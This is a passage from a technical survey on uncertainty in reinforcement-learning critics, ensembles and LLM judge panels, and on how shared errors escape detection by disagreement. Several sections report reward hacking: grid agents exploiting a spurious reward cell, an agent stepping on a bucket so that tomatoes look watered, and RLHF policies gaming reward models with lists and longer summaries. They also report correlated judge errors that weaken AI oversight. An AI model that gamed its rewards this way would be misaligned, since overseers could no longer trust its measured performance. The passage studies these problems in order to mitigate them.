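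The ensemble members probably do worse because each generates only a tenth of its training data. Lin and colleagues tested this by training pairs of agents on identical batches, with one agent acting in 90% of episodes and the other in 10%. The agent that acted less did significantly worse, by an amount comparable to the ensemble members' shortfall, and games with large gaps in one experiment tended to have large gaps in the other. Since both agents saw the same data, the difference must come from how much of it each had generated. The ensemble members did better than the agent that acted in 10% of episodes, which suggests that the more varied data from ten policies helped.

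A larger store of past data helped in two of the robot tasks but mostly not in the four Atari games tested. Using fewer members, or sharing more layers between them, improved the individual members but made their votes more alike, which reduced the benefit of voting. A more promising method trained each member to predict the other members' values as an extra task. This reduced the performance loss on both Atari and the robot tasks, but it might also make the members' errors more similar, so their disagreement would reveal fewer of them.

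A designer who wants to use disagreement mainly as a warning can avoid much of this problem by training several critics for a single actor that generates all the data. But if a bonus for disagreement guides the actor, its data will still differ from what the final, reward-seeking policy would produce.

### Searching with uncertainty

An agent that plans can look for uncertainty several steps ahead. Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method in the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero, builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. In each round it follows promising actions down the tree, adds a new state at the end, estimates that state's value with a network, and passes the result back up. It gives a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, but this bonus is based on visit counts within the search, not on whether the network has been trained on data about those states.

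Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add this missing information. Their search tracks a variance alongside each value and ranks actions by value plus β times uncertainty. For a path of T steps from the current state, the variance is

Var = Σₜ γ²ᵗ Var(reward at step t) + γ²ᵀ Var(value of the last state)

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. Like the uncertainty Bellman equation, this assumes independent errors at different steps. For example, if the first reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, the second reward is certain, and the state after two steps has a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance with a discount of 0.9 is 0.01 + 0.656 × 0.04 = 0.036. The standard deviation is 0.19. When several paths start with the same action, the method averages their standard deviations, which gives an upper limit on the standard deviation of their average value. Two paths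 with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 get a combined figure of 0.2, although the correct figure would be 0.16 if their errors were independent.

Value estimates remain uncertain even when the agent knows the rules of the environment. AlphaZero, for example, can predict the next position exactly, but it learned its values from a limited number of games.

Oren and colleagues also prove that if an agent knows how states follow one another and has to learn only the rewards, setting β to 1/√δ makes the score an upper bound on the best achievable value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 90% confidence, β is 3.16. The proof assumes that the reward estimates are right on average. If every estimate gave a value of 0.40 to an action worth 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the upper bound would be only 0.416 and the agent might never try the action. To prevent this, the method gives unobserved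 actions the largest variance that the range of rewards allows, and in large environments it estimates how new a state is by random network distillation or approximate counts. These measures do not depend on agreement between critics, so they would mark c as uncertain in the earlier example, where the critics agreed, provided the error came from a lack of data.

AlphaZero with this search found correct programs in Subleq, a minimal assembly language, from far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero. It also solved versions of Deep Sea that the ordinary algorithms could not solve in a reasonable number of samples. Deep Sea is the grid task where the agent must go right at every step. A version that estimated uncertainty without the search was considerably slower, so passing uncertainty through the tree seems to have helped.

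Subtracting the uncertainty would make the same search favor routes with less of it. Suppose one route has a value of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.30, and another has a value of 0.85 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With β = 1, the scores are 1.20 and 0.90, so the agent explores the first route. With β = −1, they are 0.60 and 0.80, so it takes the second. The experiments concern exploration, so they provide no evidence on how well the cautious version works.

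### Penalising disagreement in the actor

A safety-minded designer may care more about rare disasters than about average performance. If a policy has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 10 in the rest, its average cost is only 0.5, which may be within the permitted limit. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) addresses this by penalizing disagreement between five critics that predict future cost. The method builds on PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much one update can change the probability of an action.

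The penalty comes from a formula for pricing financial options, but in this setting the formula reduces to a constant (about 0.014) times the critics' standard deviation. The actor's update uses

advantage = reward advantage − λ × (cost advantage + β × penalty)

where an advantage measures how much better or more costly an action is than the average action in that state. The method rescales the reward part and the bracket separately so that neither swamps the other. It raises λ when the observed average cost exceeds the limit and can lower it to zero when the cost is below. The penalty changes only the actor. The critics keep learning from ordinary targets, so, unlike a penalty inside the TD target, it does not alter the estimates whose disagreement it measures.

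Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with six other methods on five simulated robot tasks, running each method with five seeds per task. No other method had both a higher average return and a lower cost in the worst 5% of episodes than BCPPO on any task. But BCPPO was clearly better on both measures in only three of the 30 comparisons, judging by 95% confidence intervals. On the Ant task, λ was above zero in just 0.1% of updates, so the penalty cannot explain the result there.

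Shorter runs compared penalizing disagreement with ignoring it and with rewarding it. The table shows average returns on two navigation tasks, along with the average cost in the worst 5% of episodes. Each policy had only 20 test episodes, so the second figure is the cost of its single worst episode, averaged over five seeds.

| Use of disagreement | Button1, return | Button1, worst cost | Push1, return | Push1, worst cost |
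|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 16.3 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| None | 15.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Bonus | 14.3 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

The bonus had the highest worst cost on both tasks, as expected if disagreement marks risky actions. The bonus and the penalty differ in more than sign, because the bonus belongs to the reward part of the formula and so still acts when λ is zero. The penalty showed no clear benefit over ignoring disagreement. On Push1 it lowered the worst cost by 0.03, far less than the variation between seeds, and lost most of the return. On a third task, Hopper, the three versions had almost the same worst cost.

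Hou and colleagues also found that the disagreement did not track the size of the critics' prediction errors, but did respond to missing training data. Over 223,607 transitions from 15 trained policies, its average rank correlation with error size was −0.03, which is no better than chance. When they removed one region of states from the critics' training data, a transition from that region had higher disagreement than one from elsewhere 75% of the time, compared with 59% when they removed the same amount of data at random.

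The difference is plausibly due to the critics' shared TD target, since errors in the target do not show up as disagreement between them. When the researchers trained the critics on observed costs instead, removing the region improved the correlation with error by 0.13, compared with 0.003 for the TD target. With a second way of choosing the region, neither improvement was large. BCPPO therefore makes the actor avoid poorly covered actions, which may or may not be the ones with wrong values.

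### Falling back on a safer policy

Handing over control is the strongest response to a flag, and it requires a second policy whose return the designer has measured. Suppose this fallback policy earns 0.70 from the state in the three-action example, and the agent hands over control when the standard deviation of the value estimates for its chosen action exceeds 0.1. If the agent chooses b, the flag triggers the fallback, which earns 0.05 less than b's true value of 0.75. If it chooses c, the standard deviation is only 0.005, so the agent takes c and earns 0.30 less than the fallback would have.

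Triggering the fallback whenever the pessimistic score is below 0.70 gives the same two results. Detecting errors that the critics share requires a trigger that does not depend on their agreement, such as a run of returns below the predicted values. Hou and colleagues mention SteinGate, which decides when to switch to recovery by comparing distributions rather than measuring disagreement between critics. Any trigger must act while the fallback policy can still recover, because a safe policy for a standing robot may be useless once the robot is falling.

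### Limiting how far the policy moves

A designer can also limit the harm from wrong values, without knowing which ones are wrong, by keeping the new policy close to one that already works. A standard method starts with a policy trained to imitate the data, multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ), where Q is the critic's value estimate for that action, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger η gives the critic's estimates more influence over the policy.

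Suppose the imitated policy chooses between a and c with equal probability, and the critic's values are the means from the earlier table. The true average value of the resulting policy is:

| η | With the critic's values | With the true values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

A small η makes the error at c almost harmless. Unlike a penalty on disagreement, it works even when all the critics share the error. But it would also give up most of the improvement available from an accurate critic.

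In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a general limit on the harm. If the critic's error is at most ε for every action, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most ½(e^(2ηε) − 1). With an error of 0.05, this limit is 5 percentage points at η = 1 and 86 at η = 10. They call this exponential amplification, but the bound is loose. In the worst case, the critic overrates some actions by 0.05 and underrates all the others by 0.05. Calculating the shift directly for that case gives at most 2.5 points at η = 1 and 24 at η = 10, so the harm still grows quickly with η.

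Their method, TRQAM, fine-tunes flow policies, which generate an action by gradually transforming random noise. Instead of fixing η, the designer sets a budget for the KL divergence between the new policy and the imitated one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. TRQAM estimates it at every update and pulls the new policy toward the imitated one more strongly if the estimate is above the budget, and less strongly if it is below. The measured divergence stayed within 5% of the budget on average.

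On 50 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, TRQAM reached a mean success rate of 68% in offline training. QAM, the same approach with a fixed strength, reached 35%, and the best other method reached 46%. TRQAM still reached 63% when it used one budget for all the tasks instead of a budget tuned for each type of task. In a separate test where a robot arm had to pick up a can, QAM's success rate fell from over 80% to almost zero during training, while TRQAM's remained stable.

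Dong and colleagues tested how well the trust region (the limit on policy change) works with worse critics by cutting the ensemble from ten critics to two. They did this on ten of the tasks, with eight seeds each.

| Method | 10 critics | 2 critics |
|---|---|---|
| TRQAM | 73% | 69% |
| QAM, without the trust region | 37% | 30% |

TRQAM lost less, which fits the idea that a trust region reduces the effect of critic errors. The difference is modest, though, and results varied by task. On one block-moving task, TRQAM's success rate fell from 42% to 24%. QAM had success rates of 6% or less on four of the ten tasks even with ten critics, so its performance on those could not fall much further. The paper also assumes that using fewer critics leads to larger errors, but does not measure the errors.

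In TRQAM, disagreement does not affect the size of the budget. A designer could reduce the budget when critics disagree, but should probably also keep a fixed upper limit, since a budget that grew with agreement would give the policy the most freedom at actions like c. The right limit depends on whether the agent can correct its mistakes. In the largest maze, TRQAM used a budget of 0.5 offline and raised it to 3.0 when the agent began collecting its own data. Keeping it at 0.5 slowed learning considerably.

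### Testing an update before accepting it

Another way to limit harm is to predict the effect of an update and reject it if the resulting policy looks worse. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use such a gate against reward hacking, where an agent earns a high recorded reward by doing something its designer did not intend. Their method, MCVL, decides whether each new transition may enter the training data:

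1. Compare the observed reward with the prediction of a learned reward model. If they are close, accept the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent and train both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. Simulate both resulting policies and score them with a frozen copy of the agent's current reward model and critic. The score is the sum of the predicted rewards over several steps plus the critic's value for the final state, with the usual discounts.
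4. Accept the transition if including it does not lower the score. If it does, discard the transition and restart the episode.

Freezing the critic prevents a corrupted reward from changing the value estimates used to check it. If a faulty sensor reports a reward of 5 for a useless action, a critic that was still being updated would soon rate that action highly, whereas the frozen critic still uses the values the agent had before the fault.

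If the estimator is within ε of the intended return for both policies, an accepted transition can lower the intended return by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.05, the largest possible loss is 0.10. Errors that affect both policies equally cancel out, so an estimator that rates both 0.3 too high still ranks them correctly. But an error that favours one policy can make the gate choose the wrong one. In the three-action example, the frozen critic values a at 0.78 and c at 0.94, so the gate would accept a transition that moves the policy from a to c.

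Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. In one grid task, the agent is meant to push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5. Ordinary agents learned to exploit such loopholes in every task. By the end of training, MCVL performed about as well on the intended objective as an agent trained on the true reward. In a version of the box task where the agent could collect the 5 without interfering with moving the box, the gate accepted every transition, so it was not rejecting rewards just because they were surprising.

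The gate depends on starting with a sound estimator. For the grid tasks, the agent first trained in versions without the loophole. For the robot tasks, data from random actions were enough because random actions seldom triggered the faults. The main experiments also simulated the two policies with the environment's true dynamics, which a real agent may not have. In a task about watering tomatoes, stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The gate prevented hacking there only when it had a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition.

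## Errors that all the estimates share

If all the estimates share an error, it cancels when they are compared. Adding more estimates that share it, or measuring their disagreement more carefully, does not reveal it. To detect it, a designer needs information from outside the set of estimates or an assumption about which errors are possible.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Write the estimate of critic i as the true value plus that critic's error:

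V_i(s) = V(s) + e_i(s)

Now add the same amount h(s) to every critic's estimate, where h can differ from state to state. The difference between critics i and j becomes

[V_i(s) + h(s)] − [V_j(s) + h(s)] = V_i(s) − V_j(s)

The standard deviation, the range and every other statistic built from differences stay the same, whatever h is.

The estimates contain no more information about h than their differences do. Suppose three critics give a state the values 0.70, 0.73 and 0.76. The true value could be 0.73, with errors of −0.03, 0 and 0.03, or it could be 0.40, with errors of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves the same limit for panels of judges that score a language model's answers. If the true quality rises by h and every judge's error falls by h, all the scores stay the same, so no calculation on the scores alone can recover h.

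The Bellman equation adds an assumption that rules out many shared errors, provided that the recorded rewards are right and the data are complete. If the rewards may be wrong, it rules out none. For any h, the values V + h satisfy the equation exactly when the recorded reward is

r(s) + h(s) − γ E[ h(s′) ]

For example, let h be 0.1 at s1 on the four-state chain and 0 elsewhere. A faulty sensor could record rewards of 0.1 at s1 and −0.09 at s0 when both true rewards are 0. Every critic would then learn a value of 0.91 for s1 instead of 0.81. The values for the other states would be correct, and there would be no TD errors.

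### A false step in the data

Estimates of value, distance and density can share errors, even though they measure different quantities, because they all depend on the same record of what happened. For example, if the recording software always loses the observation of s1 after s0, the log will show the agent moving directly from s0 to s2, and all three estimates will be based on that incorrect transition.

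| Quantity | Learned from the log | Correct | Value of s0 implied by the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of s0 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| Distance from s0 to g | 2 | 3 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Density M(s0, g) | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 |

The three estimates agree exactly, and all are 0.081 too high. The other checks also pass. A learned model predicts the same false step, so its rollouts also give 0.81. The triangle inequality holds, because the distances from s0 to s2 and from s2 to g are both 1. The backward Bellman equation gives 0.9 × M(s0, s2) = 0.81. Doubly robust evaluation adds no correction, because every TD error is zero.

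The estimates agree despite the error because the consistency conditions hold in any environment, even an imaginary one. In the log, s0 leads to s2, which does not happen in the real environment, and the estimates are exactly right for the chain in the log. Adding another condition that holds in every environment would not reveal the error.

A fault that occurs only some of the time can make the estimates disagree slightly. If the software loses s1 in half the episodes, the critic and the density both give 0.77 for s0. Quasimetric reinforcement learning, which assumes that moves are deterministic, still gives a distance of 2 and so a value of 0.81. The gap of 0.04 would not trigger a threshold of 0.1. The gap also arises because the assumption of deterministic moves fails, so a truly random environment would produce the same one.

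### Where shared errors come from

Critics trained on the same data can share an error even when the records are correct. If an action succeeds half the time but happened to succeed in eight of the ten recorded attempts, critics trained on all ten will tend to learn a success rate of 0.8. *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (2022), which introduced MeanQ, points out that critics cannot be fully independent if they use one another's estimates in their targets. Drawing their training data from one policy and one store of past transitions correlates them further.

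Critics trained on the same TD target all learn any error it contains. In *DNS* (2022), ten such critics became almost identical after about fifteen training steps.

If an agent records a high reward for standing in the shower, the reward may be genuine or the sensor may be faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses this example to illustrate a "no free lunch" theorem. Without some assumption about how rewards can be corrupted, the agent has no grounds for preferring the shower to baking cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the false one.

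If two networks share an encoder that gives s0 and s1 the same features, neither network can distinguish the two states, as in the density check.

The data may leave out a hidden state that influenced both the recorded actions and their results. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 when a hidden condition holds, which is half the time, and 0 otherwise. The data come from an expert who can see the condition and takes the action 90% of the time when it holds and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The action's average reward in the data is then 0.9. An agent that can't see the condition and always takes the action will average only 0.5, but every critic trained on the data will learn a value of 0.9, however many records there are.

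Critics with the same functional form and regularisation (training terms that favour simpler functions) can all miss the same detail. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that ensembles and related methods leave this bias out of their estimates of epistemic uncertainty. They trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right. Regularisation kept the networks from learning the left side, but epistemic uncertainty there remained low. The ensemble's estimate of noise in the data also included the networks' errors, although that region had almost no noise. The example is one-dimensional supervised regression, but critics that predict a distribution of returns could represent bias as randomness in the same way.

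### How correlation hides error

In practice, errors are usually partly shared. Suppose there are K critics, and that over some chosen set of states each critic's error has mean 0 and variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between two critics' errors. The error of the critics' mean then has the variance

Var(mean error) = (1/K²) [ Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ² ] = σ² [ 1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K ]

Here it is convenient to measure disagreement by the variance between the critics, dividing by K. For any set of numbers, this variance equals the average square minus the square of the average. The expected disagreement is therefore σ² minus the variance above:

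Expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K

The two quantities always add up to σ². Correlation leaves the total unchanged and moves error from the part that disagreement measures to the part that it misses. For ten critics with σ² = 1, the figures are:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective ensemble size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
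| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

As ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the variance of the mean's error becomes nine times larger while the disagreement falls to a tenth. A designer who took low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore trust the ensemble most when its average was least accurate. If every critic also overestimates by the same constant b, the mean squared error of their average rises by b² and the disagreement does not change.

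The last column gives the number of independent critics whose average would be as accurate:

effective size = K / [ 1 + (K − 1)ρ ]

At ρ = 0.5, a hundred critics have an effective size of 1.98, and adding more cannot raise it above 2. In general, the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) describes the two extremes for agents that learn Q-values, which get the full benefit of averaging at ρ = 0 and none at ρ = 1.

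A designer cannot calculate ρ from the critics' outputs alone, because it is the correlation between their errors. The outputs of two good critics correlate strongly because both follow the true values. Measuring ρ requires reference values, and noise in those values can look like a shared error. If the critics' errors are independent with variance 1, and the reference has noise of variance 1, the measured correlation is 0.5 although the true correlation is 0.

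### How selection amplifies the error

An agent that chooses among many candidate actions tends to choose ones it overrates. Suppose N candidates are equally good, and the errors in the critics' mean estimate are Gaussian and independent between candidates. The table shows the average overestimate for the highest-rated candidate, again for ten critics with an error variance of 1.

| Candidates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
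|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 2.40 | 3.09 |

With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.5 between the critics' errors, the mean of ten critics overstates the winner's value by about 1.9, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the mean's error. A single critic would overstate it by 2.5, so the nine extra critics remove only about a quarter of the overstatement. If the errors were independent, the extra critics would remove more than two thirds of it.

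The critics' disagreement about the candidate with the highest mean does not reveal whether they overestimate its value. When the errors are Gaussian and equally correlated, the differences between the critics are independent of the error in their mean, so the expected disagreement for this candidate is 0.45, the same as for one chosen at random. As in the three-action example, subtracting a penalty for disagreement does not stop the agent from choosing an overrated action.

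Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on the expected overstatement that also covers candidates whose errors depend on one another:

overstatement ≤ √( 2v ln N )

Here v is the variance of the mean's error, and the proof requires errors with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. With v = 0.55 and N = 100, the limit is 2.25. The expected loss in true quality relative to the best candidate is at most twice this limit. In the table this loss is zero, because all the candidates are equally good and only the estimate is wrong.

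The limit leaves out any error that is the same for every candidate. If the value estimates for all the actions in a state are 10 too high, the agent still picks the best action. But the error does harm elsewhere, because it makes the actions that lead to this state look better than they are.

When an actor adjusts a continuous action, neighbouring actions have similar errors, so the effective number of candidates is smaller than the number of possible actions. It still grows with the size of the action space and the length of training.

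### Reward-model ensembles

The most detailed evidence on shared errors comes from language model experiments, which test reward models and judges, not critics trained by TD. Unlike a TD critic, a reward model does not bootstrap, and it usually stays fixed while a policy learns to exploit it. The experiments show how ensembles can fail, but they don't measure how strongly the errors of TD critics correlate.

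Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the same language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models in each set were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest size on a summarisation task, their accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

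The differences appeared when a reward model chose the best of several outputs. Other reward models from the same pretraining run rated the chosen outputs more highly than models from different runs did. Two reward models from different runs chose different outputs from the same set of 16 more than half the time. Sharing a pretraining run therefore gave the models some of the same errors, which fine-tuning with new seeds did not remove.

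Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five reward models. On the summarisation task, they used a larger reward model to compare each chosen summary with one from the starting policy.

| Scores used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, average | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

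Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference in general, and taking the minimum was usually worse.

The ensembles did not prevent reward hacking when the policy trained against them. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. The same patterns appeared when a policy trained against the individual members, so the members agreed in rewarding them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy produces outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

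The larger reward model used in their evaluation might also share the ensembles' errors, because it had learned from the same preference data. When the researchers instead used a different language model that had not been trained on those data, they found more cases in which further training made the policy worse.

### Correlated errors between language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes by comparing the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. So did pairs of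 more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to each answer. It also reports that all nine models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

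Two studies from 2026 calculate effective panel sizes with the formula above. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote scored 72.0%, about the same as the best single model (71.8%), while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

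People disagreed a lot on some of Kohli's items, so a few of the "shared errors" may come from questions without a clear answer. But the effective size was also about 2 on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied that kind of task in more detail. Their main panel consisted of five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts. They also tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose errors correlated far more than those of the small models. The table includes a panel of four reward models from Afrin and Shihab's experiments, with correlations calculated here from the effective sizes.

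| Panel | Members | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Afrin and Shihab, reward models | 4 | 0.52–0.56 | 1.5–1.6 |

Effective size describes the variance of an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. The three leading models were right 92% of the time, but their errors often coincided. When errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable.

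A vote can therefore be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option, so the vote could not identify the right one.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether ensembles help when an agent searches for high scores. They used five reward models to choose among 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five models' scores reduced how much the chosen solution was overrated and raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, compared with using single models. None of five other selection rules, including a penalty for disagreement, chose significantly better solutions than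 the plain average. Only 3% of the attempted solutions, all written by a small model, were correct, so the test provides little evidence about stronger models. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guaranteed limit on the error from a sample of checked answers, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Whether diversity solves the problem

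These ensembles may not have been diverse enough, and different data, architectures or objectives might make the errors differ. The pretraining results support this, since changing the seed early in training helped more than changing it late. Hossain and colleagues found further support when they combined models of different ability. The errors of leading and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective size from 1.9 to 3.8.

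However, a difference helps only if it affects the cause of the shared error, so even differences that seem large may not help much. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Google models. Kohli's seven families still produced the equivalent of about two independent votes.

| Shared cause | Difference that can reveal it | Difference that cannot |
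|---|---|---|
| Chance patterns in the data | Critics trained on separately collected data | New random seeds |
| False steps or rewards | A second, independent recording | Resampling the same log |
| Encoder | Separate encoders with different objectives | More heads on the same encoder |
| TD target | A separate target for each critic | More critics with the same target |
| Hidden state | Models that make different assumptions about it | More data from the same source |
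| Functional form or regularisation | Different architectures or weaker regularisation | New random seeds |

Data from different sources must also be kept separate during training. Suppose a second logger records the chain correctly and supplies half the data. If one critic learns from each logger, their estimates for s0 are 0.81 and 0.729, and the difference reveals the fault. If both critics learn from the combined data, both estimate 0.77 and the fault goes undetected.

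*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) varies assumptions instead of data. It trains several models of the environment that all fit the records but differ in how a hidden variable works, then measures the spread of Q across them. In the earlier example of the expert, one model could attribute the average reward of 0.9 to the action, while another attributes it to the hidden condition. If they valued the action at 0.9 and 0.5, the standard deviation of 0.2 would show uncertainty that ordinary critics miss. The method works only if at least one of the models is close to the truth.

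A training objective can also encourage estimates to differ. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) penalises models whose outputs respond to small input changes in the same way. Suppose two sensor readings, x and y, are always equal in the data, and the true value equals x. One critic might learn x and the other y, so they would disagree whenever the readings differed. But if every recorded return is 0.1 too high, the critics learn x + 0.1 and y + 0.1. Both estimates then contain the same error, even though the critics respond to different inputs as the objective requires.

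Greater diversity can make critics' errors less correlated but their average less accurate. Suppose each of ten critics has an error made up of a shared part with variance 0.5 and a separate part with variance 0.5. Then ρ is 0.5 and the mean's error has a variance of 0.55. If a new training method raises the variance of the separate parts to 2, ρ falls to 0.2 and the effective size doubles to 3.6, but the variance of the mean's error rises to 0.70 because the critics are noisier and the shared part has not changed. On one of two test sets, the mixed panel of Hossain and colleagues had a larger effective size than the three leading models but a less accurate majority vote (91.5% against 93.3%). On the other set, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

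In reinforcement learning, collecting separate data has another drawback. Lin and colleagues found that agents learn poorly from experience that other agents generated. A designer might therefore let one actor generate most of the data and use other policies only to fill gaps.

One estimate with independent errors may be more useful for detecting errors than many similar estimates. Disagreement among the ten critics whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is unrelated to the error of their mean. If the designer adds an eleventh critic of the same kind, the gap between its estimate and the mean of the ten has a correlation of only 0.09 with the mean's error. If the added estimator instead has independent errors with the same variance, the correlation is 0.60. Even with four times the error variance, the correlation is 0.35, so a less accurate estimator can still be a better check.

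## Testing a disagreement flag against measured returns

A disagreement flag is useful if the estimates it marks are wrong more often than those it leaves unmarked. Comparing both groups with measured returns can test this. Returns do not depend on any critic's output, so the comparison can also reveal errors that the critics share.

### A test protocol

The designer freezes the policy, the critics and the flag's threshold, and then takes five steps:

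1. Sample states that the policy visits, and a separate group that it might reach, for example after a few random actions.
2. Run repeated episodes from each state and average the discounted returns. To test Q(s, a), make the agent take action a first and then follow the policy.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the returns by the square root of the number of episodes. This gives the standard error of the average.
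4. Label an estimate as bad if it differs from the average return by more than a limit set in advance.
5. Compare the labels with the flags.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, used a similar procedure on two simulated control tasks. They froze a partly trained policy and trained only the critics for two million steps. For each task, they chose 120 states, ranging from common ones to ones the policy almost never reaches, and averaged the returns of 16 episodes from each state.

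The limit in step 4 should reflect the harm an error would do. If the agent uses the values only to choose between actions, an estimate is harmful when it leads the agent to choose an action with a clearly lower measured return than an alternative. If the agent hands over control when the value is low, overestimates matter most.

The standard error of the mean return has to be well below the error at which an estimate counts as bad. Suppose that limit is 0.1 and returns have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 episodes per state, the standard error is 0.05, and an exactly correct estimate gets labeled bad about 4.6% of the time. Among 900 such estimates, that makes about 41 false labels. With 225 episodes per state, there would be two or three. To save episodes, the designer can run a few from every state and add more only where the measured error is close to the limit.

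States from the same episode tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 states from 20 episodes give much less information than 1,000 states from separate episodes. Singh (2026, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*) accounts for this in a test of a robot model by resampling whole trajectories when computing confidence intervals. A random sample can also miss a small region. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) includes an artificial task whose true value has a spike so narrow that, by my calculation, a random sample of 1,000 states would miss it about three times in four.

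### Returns that mislead the test

Noise in the measured returns can make correct estimates look wrong, because the squared standard error adds to the average squared gap between an estimate and the measured return. If the critics are exactly right but the standard error is 0.02 in some states and 0.2 in others, the second group will seem to have errors ten times larger. A flag that reacts to noisy rewards would then appear to predict value errors. Subtracting the squared standard error from the squared gap removes this effect on average.

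Cutting episodes short also distorts the returns. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, stopping after T steps changes the return by at most γᵀ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 13.4 after 200 steps but only 0.004 after 1,000. Diaz-Bone and colleagues raised the episode limit for their test and ran up to 2,500 steps, which makes the error negligible. If the time limit is part of the task, however, the episodes should keep it.

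Adding the critic's value at the cut-off to the measured return is a poor way to account for the missing rewards, because it puts the critic's error into the reference. If the critic is 10 too high everywhere, the discount factor is 0.99 and the episodes stop after 200 steps, the reference will be 1.34 too high, and the test will show an error of 8.66 instead of 10.

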